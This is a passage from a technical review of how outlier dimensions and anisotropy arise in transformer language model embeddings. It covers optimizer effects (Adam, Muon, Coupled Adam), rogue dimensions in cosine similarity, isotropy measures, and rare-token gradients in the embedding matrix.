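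Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, achieved a similar result on a much larger scale. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on one trillion tokens and made three changes to the usual recipe:

- They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that computes the update for a whole weight matrix at once and does not scale each entry separately.
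- They used a version of RMSNorm with one scaling factor for all coordinates.
- They added a learned matrix after the embeddings, which spreads large values over many coordinates.

They report an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model trained with Adam. After compression to 4 bits, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while the Adam model averaged 26.5. The changes added about 2% overhead to training.

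The optimizer accounts for only part of this. The project's code repository, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), lists smaller training runs of 100 billion tokens each. The 1,818.56 comes from one of these. A run that differed only in using Muon for all parameters, and so didn't use Adam at all, had an excess kurtosis of 361.35, which is about a fifth as much but still far from zero. The rest most likely comes from components that still treated coordinates separately, such as the scaling factors in the normalization layers.

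Anything that treats coordinates differently can apparently align a large value with an axis, and Adam has a stronger effect than LayerNorm's separate scaling factors. This helps reconcile the findings on LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues removed the scaling factors, kept Adam and still found outliers. Park and colleagues removed Adam, kept the scaling factors and found weaker outliers. When they removed both and added the embedding matrix, the outliers almost disappeared. The studies used different models and measures of kurtosis, so this explanation is plausible, but no single controlled experiment has shown it.

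Changing the optimizer after pretraining has a less consistent effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four benchmarks but slightly higher on at least one other. If the outliers form early in pretraining, short fine-tuning probably would not remove them.

Training can also keep Adam and penalize large activations directly. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* describes a training method that penalizes kurtosis and limits the range of each layer's inputs. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way on 20 billion tokens performed about as well with 4-bit weights and activations as a standard 16-bit model. *TWEO* (CVPR 2026) reports that adding one term to the loss reduced the largest activations from more than 10,000 to less than 20, with performance comparable to ordinary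 training. Transformers evidently do not need extreme values to learn from text with a skewed distribution.

Skewed token frequencies could still be necessary for outlier dimensions to form, because every language model in these experiments learned from text or code in which some tokens are far more common than others. The experiments varied the training method and held the token distribution fixed. To find out whether the skew contributes, researchers would have to vary the token distribution and hold the training method fixed.

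He and colleagues found one place, the inputs to the unembedding matrix, where kurtosis was about as high with the Outlier Protected block as with the standard one, though the most extreme values rarely occurred there in either design. They suggest that outliers arise partly from the prediction task itself, and that this is most visible at the end of the network, where the model converts its hidden state into scores for each token. Those scores have to reflect how common each token is, so the evidence about optimizers weakens the frequency explanation least at the final layer.

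## How a few coordinates make embeddings anisotropic

In the four models where researchers have checked this most closely, the similarity among hidden states comes mostly from a few very large coordinates rather than being spread over hundreds. Outlier dimensions therefore produce much of the anisotropy that the frequency account treats as a related symptom, or even as a step toward outliers.

Ethayarajh ran sentences from a set of similarity benchmarks through BERT, GPT-2 and the older recurrent network ELMo, and averaged the cosine similarity between random pairs of words in each layer. The average was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. It generally rose with depth, although BERT's next-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. Ethayarajh concluded that the word vectors occupy a narrow cone. Since nearly all the layers that use context were more anisotropic than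 the input layers, he suggested that anisotropy is inherent to processing context, or at least a by-product of it. He did not examine which coordinates the anisotropy came from.

### The contribution of each coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel could divide it up. For two hidden states $u$ and $v$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

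The contribution of coordinate $i$ is the average of its term over $n$ random pairs of tokens:

$$CC_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,v)} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d} CC_i = A$$

The contributions sum to the average cosine $A$, so $CC_i/A$ is coordinate $i$'s share. If 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

A coordinate needs a large mean to have a large share. For two independent draws, the average of $u_i v_i$ is the squared mean $\mu_i^2$, so if the hidden states have similar lengths, $CC_i$ is about $\mu_i^2$ divided by the average squared length. A coordinate with extreme values, such as 100 and −100, would contribute nothing to $A$ if its mean were zero.

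XLNet's last layer is the clearest case. Coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the other 767 have an average of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Treating coordinate 667 as constant and the others as independent noise gives

$$A \approx \frac{180^2}{180^2 + 767 \times 0.77^2} = \frac{32{,}400}{32{,}855} \approx 0.99$$

Two tokens could be unrelated in 767 of their 768 coordinates and still have a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured average is lower, at 0.884, probably because coordinate 667 is not constant across tokens. If 5% of tokens had values near zero in that coordinate, about a tenth of random pairs would include such a token, and the average would fall to about 0.89.

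Timkey and van Schijndel used BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They fed the models about 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia in sequences of 128 and drew 500,000 pairs of tokens.

They also asked whether the large coordinates determine which pairs count as similar, because a high average cosine doesn't show this. A coordinate with the same huge value for every token would raise all the cosines, but the differences between pairs would still come from the other coordinates. So they removed the largest contributors, recalculated the cosines for the same pairs, and computed the squared correlation $r^2$ between the old and new values. An $r^2$ near 1 means the removed coordinates hardly affected which pairs looked similar.

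| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of largest coordinate | Share of three largest | $r^2$ without the largest | $r^2$ without three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, embedding layer | 0.484 | 5.4% | 15.6% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
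| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 11 of BERT, cosine similarities computed without the largest coordinate explain less than 5% of the variance in the original ones ($r^2 < 0.05$), so any study that used cosine similarity in that layer was mostly measuring one number per token. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates each contribute about 27% of the anisotropy. Removing one of them has little effect, but removing all three lowers $r^2$ to 0.352. In the older static embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than 10.5%, and $r^2$ stayed above 0.98 after the largest was removed.

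Straight-line (Euclidean) distance has the same weakness. In layer 9 of GPT-2, $r^2$ for distances was 0.990 with one coordinate removed and 0.002 with three removed. (Timkey and van Schijndel also report results for removing five coordinates, but in every transformer layer these match the results for three to all three decimals, so that column may be a repeat.)

Removing a dominant coordinate leaves more anisotropy than the other coordinates' shares add up to, because it shortens the vectors. In layer 11 of BERT, the other 767 coordinates contribute only about 0.06 to the average cosine when the vector lengths include the huge coordinate, and the remaining cosine is higher without it. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore measured again with the top five coordinates removed, and the average cosine stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model. That is still above the value of about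 0.1 for Word2Vec and GloVe, so a small part of the anisotropy has some other source.

The large coordinates also undermine Ethayarajh's conclusion that word vectors in the last layer of GPT-2 are almost entirely specific to their context. He measured how much a word's vector changes with context by taking the average cosine between occurrences of the same word and subtracting the average for random words, and in that layer the result was close to zero. But if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the difference cannot exceed 0.01. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the top five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were consistently more alike than random words in every layer.

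### Predictions and standardization

If a coordinate that dominates cosine similarity also dominates the model's computation, cosine similarity still reflects what the model uses. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this is the case by zeroing one coordinate at a time in each of the last four layers and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and averaged it over 10,000 predictions.

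The rogue dimensions that dominate cosine similarity often affected the predictions more than ordinary dimensions did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. This mismatch was smallest in BERT's last layer and largest in the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2, where removing the rogue dimensions changed the predictions very little.

A coordinate with a value of 180 can have almost no effect on the output probabilities if its unembedding entries are close to zero or nearly the same for all tokens. Entries close to zero add little to any logit, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. This may happen in XLNet.

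However, this finding applies to one layer at a time. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing outliers throughout a network, including XLNet, did substantial harm, while removing them from only the first or last layer of BERT did little. A coordinate can therefore matter a lot to the network even if it seems unimportant in each layer considered alone.

Cosine similarity becomes more informative after standardization, which gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

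$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $i$ over a corpus. Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardization on four datasets, with 4,577 word pairs in total, in which people rated how similar or related the two words in each pair are. They made one vector per word by averaging its hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences, then compared the similarities between vectors with the human ratings. Standardization improved the correlation in every layer except the early layers of BERT.

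Earlier work had found that the last layers match human ratings poorly, and some researchers concluded that these layers lose general word meaning as they specialize in prediction. After standardization, the later layers matched the ratings at least as well as the middle layers. The later layers had therefore kept the information, but a few coordinates had obscured it. The test covers only averaged word meanings, so the same may not be true of syntax or of meaning in a particular sentence.

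Subtracting the mean without rescaling also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The rogue dimensions there vary so much between tokens that they still determine which pairs look similar even after the mean is subtracted.

### Which comes first

The average cosine is calculated from the coordinates, so a high average cannot make a coordinate large. A component that nearly all hidden states share might, however, develop before the large coordinates do. Training could create this component across many coordinates and then concentrate it in a few, perhaps through Adam's bias toward the stored axes. Alternatively, a few coordinates could grow large for some unrelated reason, and the shared component would consist of those coordinates.

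Either history could produce the same finished model, and Timkey and van Schijndel examined only finished models. They say they did not aim to give a causal explanation, and suggest that the MultiBERTs checkpoints could show how the coordinates emerge. A useful test would track the average cosine and the largest share of it from any one coordinate during training. If the average rose while the shares were still fairly even, the shared component would have come first. He et al. found that outliers and similarity between inputs peaked at about the same time, which does not settle the order.

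Embeddings can be strongly anisotropic without a few coordinates dominating them, as in GPT-2's embedding layer. The average cosine there is 0.484, about the same as in the middle of the network, but the three largest coordinates contribute only 15.6% of it. One layer later, the average is 0.626 and the three largest contribute 63.7%, so the first layer of processing can apparently introduce the concentration. This compares layers of a trained model, so it doesn't show whether anisotropy or concentration develops first during training.

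Finding anisotropy and outlier dimensions together in hidden states supports the frequency account less than it appears to. The two would occur together if skewed token frequency caused anisotropy and anisotropy caused outliers, but they would also occur together under almost any other theory, because a coordinate with a huge mean necessarily raises the average cosine. A link between frequency and hidden-state anisotropy would count as separate evidence only if it remained after the largest coordinates were removed.

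Anisotropy in hidden states may also have causes other than token frequency. The rogue dimensions respond strongly to the first position and to full stops, and anisotropy appears even in transformers that process no words. The drift of the token embedding matrix concerns a different set of vectors, so frequency could explain that drift even if it explained none of the anisotropy in hidden states.

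### Clusters and the dispute over measurement

A single cone may be too simple a picture. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces among the hidden states of models such as BERT, and argues that isotropy exists within this structure. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) describes this result as local isotropy. The vectors of one cluster can point evenly in all directions from the cluster's centre even if that centre is far from the origin.

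Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, confirmed this for only some models. They grouped hidden states with k-means and subtracted each cluster's mean before measuring isotropy. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect that the results differ because earlier studies relied on cosine similarity. This is plausible, because centring removes a coordinate's mean but not its variance, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring was not enough in GPT-2's last layer.

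Rogue dimensions may create some of the clusters. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the values of a rogue dimension often fall into two separate groups, one of them for a particular token or position. Cai and colleagues looked for clusters after reducing the space to the three directions with the most variance. A rogue dimension with high variance would dominate those directions, and its two groups of values would look like two isolated clusters.

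*IsoScore* makes a more basic objection, which is that average cosine does not measure isotropy at all. Its definition concerns only how evenly the variance is distributed, so the position of the mean is irrelevant. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the variances of the hidden states along their principal axes, the perpendicular directions in which different coordinates no longer vary together. The published formula has several steps, but it simplifies to

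$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{d-1}$$

$k$ is roughly the number of directions along which the vectors are evenly spread. The score is 1 if all the variances are equal and 0 if all the variance lies along one line.

On text from Wikipedia, hidden states from GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) all scored below 0.18. In a space of 768 coordinates, a score of 0.18 corresponds to using about 139 directions. The score did not fall significantly in the later layers, so the rise in anisotropy with depth that Ethayarajh reported seems to come mainly from the mean of the hidden states. *IsoScore* concludes that these models use even fewer dimensions than researchers had thought, but that their hidden states do not necessarily form a narrow cone.

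*IsoScore* also reports much lower average cosines than earlier papers and attributes the difference to sampling noise, because some of those papers used as few as 1,000 pairs. Noise is unlikely to explain a large gap, since the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. The choice of text may matter more. Ethayarajh found an average of about 0.6 in layer 8 of GPT-2 with benchmark sentences, and Timkey and van Schijndel found 0.461 with longer passages from Wikipedia. Their average for the last layer, over 500,000 pairs, was still 0.885.

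Outliers also affect IsoScore. Suppose 768 coordinates are uncorrelated, and 767 have a variance of 1 while the last has a variance of 100. Then $k$ is about 70, and the score drops from 1 to 0.09. If the last variance is 1,000, the score is about 0.003. Average cosine is sensitive to a coordinate with an extreme mean, and IsoScore to one with an extreme variance. Rogue dimensions tend to have both, so a low IsoScore for GPT-2 could also come largely from a few coordinates.

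### Whether anisotropy is harmful

Researchers at first treated anisotropy as a defect, partly because subtracting the mean from static word vectors had improved their performance. They reasoned that if a model wastes most of its space, spreading the embeddings more evenly should help. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that strict isotropy, as measured by IsoScore, rules out the clusters that classifiers need.

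Separating two classes can make embeddings less isotropic. If two equally large, round clusters have a variance of 1 in each of 768 directions and their centres lie 10 units on either side of the origin, a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. But the gap between the centres adds 100 to the variance in one direction. The IsoScore is then about 0.09, nearly the same as for the single outlier coordinate above, although the classifier uses this extra variance to tell the classes apart.

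Outlier dimensions can carry this kind of information. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman et al., 2023) tested whether a threshold on a single coordinate of a model's sentence vector was enough to do each task. Coordinates with higher variance performed better, and in a few cases one coordinate beat a classifier that used the whole vector. In BERT on QNLI, a benchmark for judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, using only the largest outlier dimension lowered performance by 22.26%, while using only the fifth largest lowered it by 0.56%.

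This is compatible with the finding that rogue dimensions barely affect predictions in some last layers. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked coordinates by their contribution to cosine similarity and tested pretrained models on word prediction. Rudman and colleagues ranked coordinates by variance and tested classification tasks. A model could also start using an existing outlier when it learns a classification task, so a coordinate's usefulness for that task is weak evidence about why it became large in pretraining.

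In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), Rudman and Eickhoff added a term to the training loss that raises or lowers isotropy. The term uses IsoScore\*, a version of IsoScore that corrects the original's tendency to underestimate isotropy in small samples. Decreasing isotropy tended to improve performance, and increasing it hurt performance on nearly all the tasks and models they tried. Because they changed isotropy directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it makes anisotropy hard to regard as simply a failure of training. A model might become more anisotropic because that helps it with a task, regardless of token frequencies. Standardization can still be useful because it corrects the measurement after training without changing the model.

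### Measurements on recent models

Newer work has studied anisotropy in current models, but mostly in vectors other than hidden states. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, used IsoScore\* to measure the anisotropy of gradients in ten models, including several from the Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT families. For each layer, they found the few directions in which hidden states varied most during early training. They then removed these directions from the gradients and compared the result with that of removing an equal number of other directions.

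The gradients usually became more even without the main directions, most strongly in the first 30% of training. Bernas and colleagues see this as consistent with anisotropy that arises early and then persists. The result follows partly from the method, because the gradient of a weight matrix is a product of the layer's input and an error signal, so it tends to be large wherever the input varies a lot. The directions need not be single coordinates, so the experiment does not test whether outlier dimensions come before or after a shared component.

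Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input token embeddings of six models. These are rows of the embedding matrix, not hidden states.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

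Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model (excluding SmolLM2), based on the length of its mean vector. But that length depends on the scale of the embeddings. If the rows within each model have similar lengths, the figures imply that a typical row is roughly 100 units long in GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. By average cosine similarity, GPT-OSS-120B is less anisotropic than three of the other models.

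Apart from SmolLM2, the averages are low, so token embeddings are not always strongly anisotropic. We cannot tell from these averages whether the models' hidden states are anisotropic, or whether a few coordinates would account for it. In Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements, RoBERTa's average cosine is only 0.143 in the embedding layer but 0.745 in the last layer. The two models with the lowest averages in Shravan's comparison, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. This could be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only six models of very different sizes, but we would expect it if the pressure towards a shared direction comes from the output side, where the model has to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

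## How skewed token frequency shifts the embedding matrix

Each training step updates the output embedding of every token in a language model's vocabulary, including the many tokens that do not occur in the current text. A rare token is therefore a wrong answer in nearly all of its updates, and at any one prediction the embeddings of all the wrong answers move in the same direction. Several researchers attribute the anisotropy of embedding matrices to this effect. Their explanation fits the matrix as a whole fairly well, but it depends on the optimizer more than early researchers recognized.

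### The gradient of an output embedding

Let $w_v$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $v$, so that the token's logit is $w_v \cdot h$, and let $t$ be the correct token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to $t$:

$$L = -\log p_t = -\,w_t\cdot h + \log\sum_u e^{w_u\cdot h}$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to $w_v$ gives $p_v h$. The first term contributes $-h$ if $v$ is the correct token and nothing otherwise. With $y_v$ equal to 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, the gradient is

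$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h$$

Gradient descent moves the correct token's embedding towards the hidden state $h$, and moves every other token's embedding away from $h$ in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the model gives "of" a probability of 0.6 after "capital", and "of" is correct. The embedding of "of" then moves towards $h$ with a weight of 0.4, and the other embeddings move away from $h$ with weights that sum to 0.4.

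Averaged over the training text, the gradient for a token with frequency $f_v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[p_v h\right] - f_v\,\mathbb{E}\left[h \mid v \text{ is correct}\right]$$

The first term pushes the embedding away from hidden states and the second pulls it towards them. An untrained model gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about $1/V$, so at first the pushes are equally strong for all tokens. The pull on each token depends on its frequency. If 30,000 tokens follow Zipf's law exactly, the rarest is correct about 3 times in a million, but the untrained model gives it a probability of about 33 in a million, so its total push is about 11 times its total pull. Pushes outweigh pulls for all but the 2,750 or so most common tokens, or about 91% of the vocabulary.

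Early in training, the model also hardly distinguishes one context from another, so the average hidden state $\bar h$ is similar whichever token is correct. The gradient is therefore roughly $(1/V - f_v)\,\bar h$. Gradient descent moves the embeddings of rare tokens away from $\bar h$ and those of common tokens towards it. This lowers the logits of rare tokens in every context, so the model quickly learns to give them low probability.

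The imbalance shrinks as the model improves, so a rare token does not receive a full-sized push at every step of training. Once the model gives a one-in-a-million token an average probability of one in a million, the pushes and pulls have the same total weight. They still come from different hidden states, because the pulls come only from contexts where the token occurs.

### Representation degeneration

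Gao, He and colleagues (2019) named this drift in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a transformer to translate between English and German and projected its embeddings onto a plane. The embeddings lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity. In contrast, Word2Vec embeddings and the output weights of a handwritten-digit classifier were spread around the origin. A translation model built from LSTMs, an older recurrent design, gave similar results to the transformer, so the effect apparently doesn't require attention.

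Their theory begins with an extreme case, a token that is never the correct answer. They hold all other parameters fixed and ask which embedding $w$ minimizes the loss over $M$ hidden states:

$$\min_w\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\left(e^{h_i\cdot w} + C_i\right)$$

$C_i$ collects the contributions of the other tokens and stays constant. The loss falls whenever $h_i \cdot w$ falls, so the best embedding has a very negative dot product with every hidden state. Gao and colleagues call $v$ a uniformly negative direction if $v \cdot h_i < 0$ for all $i$. They prove that if such a direction exists, no finite embedding minimizes the loss, and the embedding can approach the optimum by moving along $v$ without limit. They also prove that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the set of all their weighted averages, does not contain the origin.

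If the hidden states are (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −2), every weighted average of them has first coordinate 1, so their hull misses the origin and (−1, 0) is a uniformly negative direction. If we add a fourth hidden state at (−1, 0), its midpoint with (1, 0) is the origin, so no direction has a negative dot product with both. The never-correct token then either has a finite best position or has no position that lowers the loss for every context.

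LayerNorm makes the required condition almost certain to hold. The normalized coordinates $\hat x_j$ sum to zero, so if a LayerNorm with nonzero scaling factors produces the hidden states, each of them satisfies

$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{\gamma_j} = \sum_j \frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j}$$

This equation describes a flat surface, so every weighted average of points on it also lies on it. The surface contains the origin only if the right-hand side is zero. Gao and colleagues point out that nothing in training requires it to be zero, and report that they also checked the condition empirically.

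But the condition can hold by only a small margin. If all 768 scaling factors are 1 and the biases average −0.03, the surface passes 0.83 units from the origin, while the hidden states are nearly 28 units long. The argument also needs both the subtraction of the mean and the biases. Many newer models use RMSNorm without a bias, which provides neither, so their hidden states may or may not surround the origin.

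Real tokens do occur, if rarely. To cover them, Gao and colleagues split the loss into the part from sentences without the token and the part from sentences with it. Let $q$ be the share of sentences that contain the token. If $w^*$ is the best embedding for the sentences without it and $w^*_q$ the best embedding overall, then

$$\lVert w^* - w^*_q\rVert^2 \le \frac{4qB}{\alpha - q(\alpha+\kappa)}$$

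Here $\alpha$ is the minimum curvature of the loss on sentences without the token, and $\kappa$ and $B$ limit the negative curvature and the size of the loss on sentences with it. The bound requires $q < \alpha/(\alpha+\kappa)$. If all three constants equal 1, a token in one sentence out of 1,000 has its optimum within 0.063 of $w^*$, whereas for a token in one sentence out of ten the limit is 0.71. Two rare tokens are both absent from nearly all the same sentences, so their optima lie close to each other. (The loss must have a finite minimum for this result to apply. That requires something extra, such as a penalty on large weights, because the loss in the first theorem flattens out towards infinity.)

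Both results assume that the rest of the model is fixed, and the first also assumes that it is already well trained. In practice, the hidden states and the embeddings change together, and the drift begins long before the model is well trained. The theorems explain why rare tokens should gather in one region, but not how they get there or what happens to common tokens.

BERT's vocabulary allows a test of the theory because it includes 994 placeholder tokens that never occurred in pretraining, either as input or as a correct answer, so training only pushed their embeddings away, as wrong answers. These embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of the rarest ordinary tokens and 0.27 with those of some of the most common ones. Rare tokens have evidently moved in much the same direction as tokens that never appear.

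Gao and colleagues tried to widen the cone by adding the average cosine similarity between embeddings to the training loss. This raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.30 to 28.38 for English-to-German translation, and lowered a recurrent language model's perplexity from 52.0 to 50.0. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that degeneration remains likely under certain conditions even with this penalty.

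### A shared shift

A round cloud of points looks like a narrow cone from a distant origin. The cone that Gao and colleagues saw may therefore come from a shift of the whole cloud rather than a collapse of the embeddings onto a few directions. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that the cone comes mostly from such a shift. In most of the models studied, the embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic when measured from their mean.

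Most work on embedding matrices uses an isotropy score based on a sum over the vocabulary:

$$Z(a) = \sum_{v=1}^{V} e^{w_v\cdot a}, \qquad I(W) = \frac{\min_a Z(a)}{\max_a Z(a)}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the unit eigenvectors $a$ of $W^\top W$, which point along the main axes of the embeddings as seen from the origin. For isotropic embeddings, $Z(a)$ is nearly the same in every direction, so the score is close to 1. Subtracting the mean embedding raises the score from 0.39 to 0.98 in BERT-base and from 0.12 to 0.91 in the smallest GPT-2. RoBERTa-large improves less, from 0.07 to 0.64.

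The score depends mainly on the length of the mean embedding $\mu$. If the embeddings are spread only modestly around $\mu$, then $Z(a)$ is about $V$ in directions perpendicular to the mean and differs from $V$ by a factor of about $e^{\lVert\mu\rVert}$ along it, so the score is close to $e^{-\lVert\mu\rVert}$. The mean embedding has a length of 0.94 in BERT-base and 2.05 in GPT-2, which gives predicted scores of 0.39 and 0.13. A large reported gain in this kind of isotropy usually means only that the embeddings have moved closer to the origin.

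The cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues also pulls the embeddings back towards the origin. It minimizes their average cosine similarity, which, as with hidden states, mostly reflects how far their mean is from the origin.

In its simplest form, the explanation for the shared shift is the common enemy effect. Each training prediction pushes the embeddings of all the wrong tokens away from the hidden state, their "common enemy", so over many predictions most embeddings accumulate a shared component. Rare tokens should accumulate the most of it, because they are seldom the correct token and so seldom pulled back toward the hidden state.

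### The gradients of rare tokens

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested whether rare tokens also cause common ones to drift. They trained six-layer transformers on WikiText-103 and divided the vocabulary into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) tokens. In plots of early training, the rare tokens separated from the others first, and the rest followed.

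Yu and colleagues then trained a model in which the rare tokens' embeddings stayed at their random starting values. The isotropy score for the whole vocabulary was 0.739, compared with 0.293 in ordinary training. Frozen random vectors naturally score well, but the score for frequent tokens, whose embeddings were trained, also rose, from 0.426 to 0.840. When they instead delayed training the rare tokens, those tokens' isotropy dropped steeply as soon as training on them began. The isotropy of frequent tokens then fell too, and the two groups became more similar. This happened whenever they began training the rare tokens, which is good evidence that the drift starts with the rare tokens and spreads to the frequent ones.

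Freezing rare tokens' embeddings is not a practical remedy, because it raised perplexity on those tokens from about 814 to 3,018. Overall perplexity stayed at about 20.8 because rare tokens make up so little of the text. To find the harmful part of a rare token's gradient, Yu and colleagues divided it into three parts: a pull towards contexts where the token is correct, a push away from contexts where the correct token is not rare, and a push away from contexts where it is another rare token. Switching off only the push from other rare tokens' contexts left the isotropy score at 0.317, close to its ordinary value. Switching off the push from non-rare tokens' contexts restored most of the isotropy and cut perplexity on rare tokens to roughly a tenth.

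Their method, adaptive gradient gating, weakens this push without removing it. It counts how often each token appeared over the last $K$ training steps, with $K$ set to one pass through the data. If the average count per step falls below a threshold, the method treats the token as rare and multiplies the push by that average. A token that appeared 50 times in 10,000 steps would receive 0.5% of the normal push. (A second gate protects the very rarest tokens from the contexts of slightly less rare ones.)

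In the main language modelling experiment, gating raised the isotropy score from 0.377 to 0.813 and lowered perplexity on rare tokens from 438.67 to 75.39. Overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The generated text contained 345 different rare tokens, up from 91 and close to the 300 in the human text.

These experiments show that the gradients of rare tokens cause much of the shift in the embedding matrix, at least in small models. They do not fully explain why those gradients have such a large effect, given that the push on a rare token is proportional to the probability the model assigns it, which soon becomes tiny.

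### Why the mean moves under Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argue that the common enemy effect is incomplete because it ignores the size of the pushes. The probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one token is correct, so the gradients over the whole vocabulary cancel:

$$\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = \left(\sum_{v} p_v - 1\right)h = 0$$

Plain gradient descent multiplies all of these gradients by the same learning rate, so the updates also sum to zero and the mean embedding cannot move, however skewed the token frequencies are. The same is true with momentum. Thousands of rare tokens may still move away from the average hidden state, but a smaller number of common tokens move far enough the other way to balance them exactly.

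Adam breaks the balance, because its running average of the squared gradient, called the second moment, differs between tokens. For a given coordinate $j$, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk express its expected value as

$$\mathbb{E}[g_{vj}^2] = \mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\left(f_v\,\mathbb{E}[(1-p_v)^2 \mid v\text{ correct}] + (1-f_v)\,\mathbb{E}[p_v^2 \mid v\text{ wrong}]\right)$$

This assumes that the squared hidden state is independent of $p_v$ and of whether $v$ is correct. Across ten checkpoints of each of three models, the conditional average for correct predictions had almost no linear relation to token frequency ($R^2 = 0.003$), while the average for wrong ones was close to proportional to it ($R^2 = 0.92$). Since $f_v$ multiplies the average for correct predictions, both parts grow in proportion to frequency. Direct measurements of the second moment confirmed this, with an average $R^2$ of 0.85.

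Adam's effective learning rate for a token $v$ is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f_v}$, where $f_v$ is the token's frequency. Under Zipf's law, the token at rank 10,000 has an effective learning rate about 100 times that of the most common token.

A three-token vocabulary shows the consequence. Suppose tokens A, B and C make up 80%, 16% and 4% of a text, the hidden state is always the number 1, and an untrained model gives each token a probability of 1/3. The average gradient of each embedding is the token's predicted probability minus its frequency. The table shows the updates in units of the learning rate, assuming Adam's running averages have settled at the true averages while the probabilities remain at 1/3. Positive updates point towards the hidden state.

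| Token | Average gradient | Average squared gradient | Gradient descent | Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (80%) | −0.467 | 0.378 | +0.467 | +0.759 | +0.990 |
| B (16%) | +0.173 | 0.164 | −0.173 | −0.427 | −0.368 |
| C (4%) | +0.293 | 0.124 | −0.293 | −0.832 | −0.622 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.222 | 0 | −0.167 | 0 |

For token C, Adam divides a gradient of 0.293 by the square root of 0.124, which gives 0.832. C now moves further than A, although its gradient is smaller. The mean embedding moves by −0.167, away from the hidden state. Coupled Adam, the optimizer that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose, divides all three gradients by the square root of the same number, 0.222, so the updates cancel again. The shift under Adam should be larger with a realistic vocabulary, since about 91% of tokens begin with a net push.

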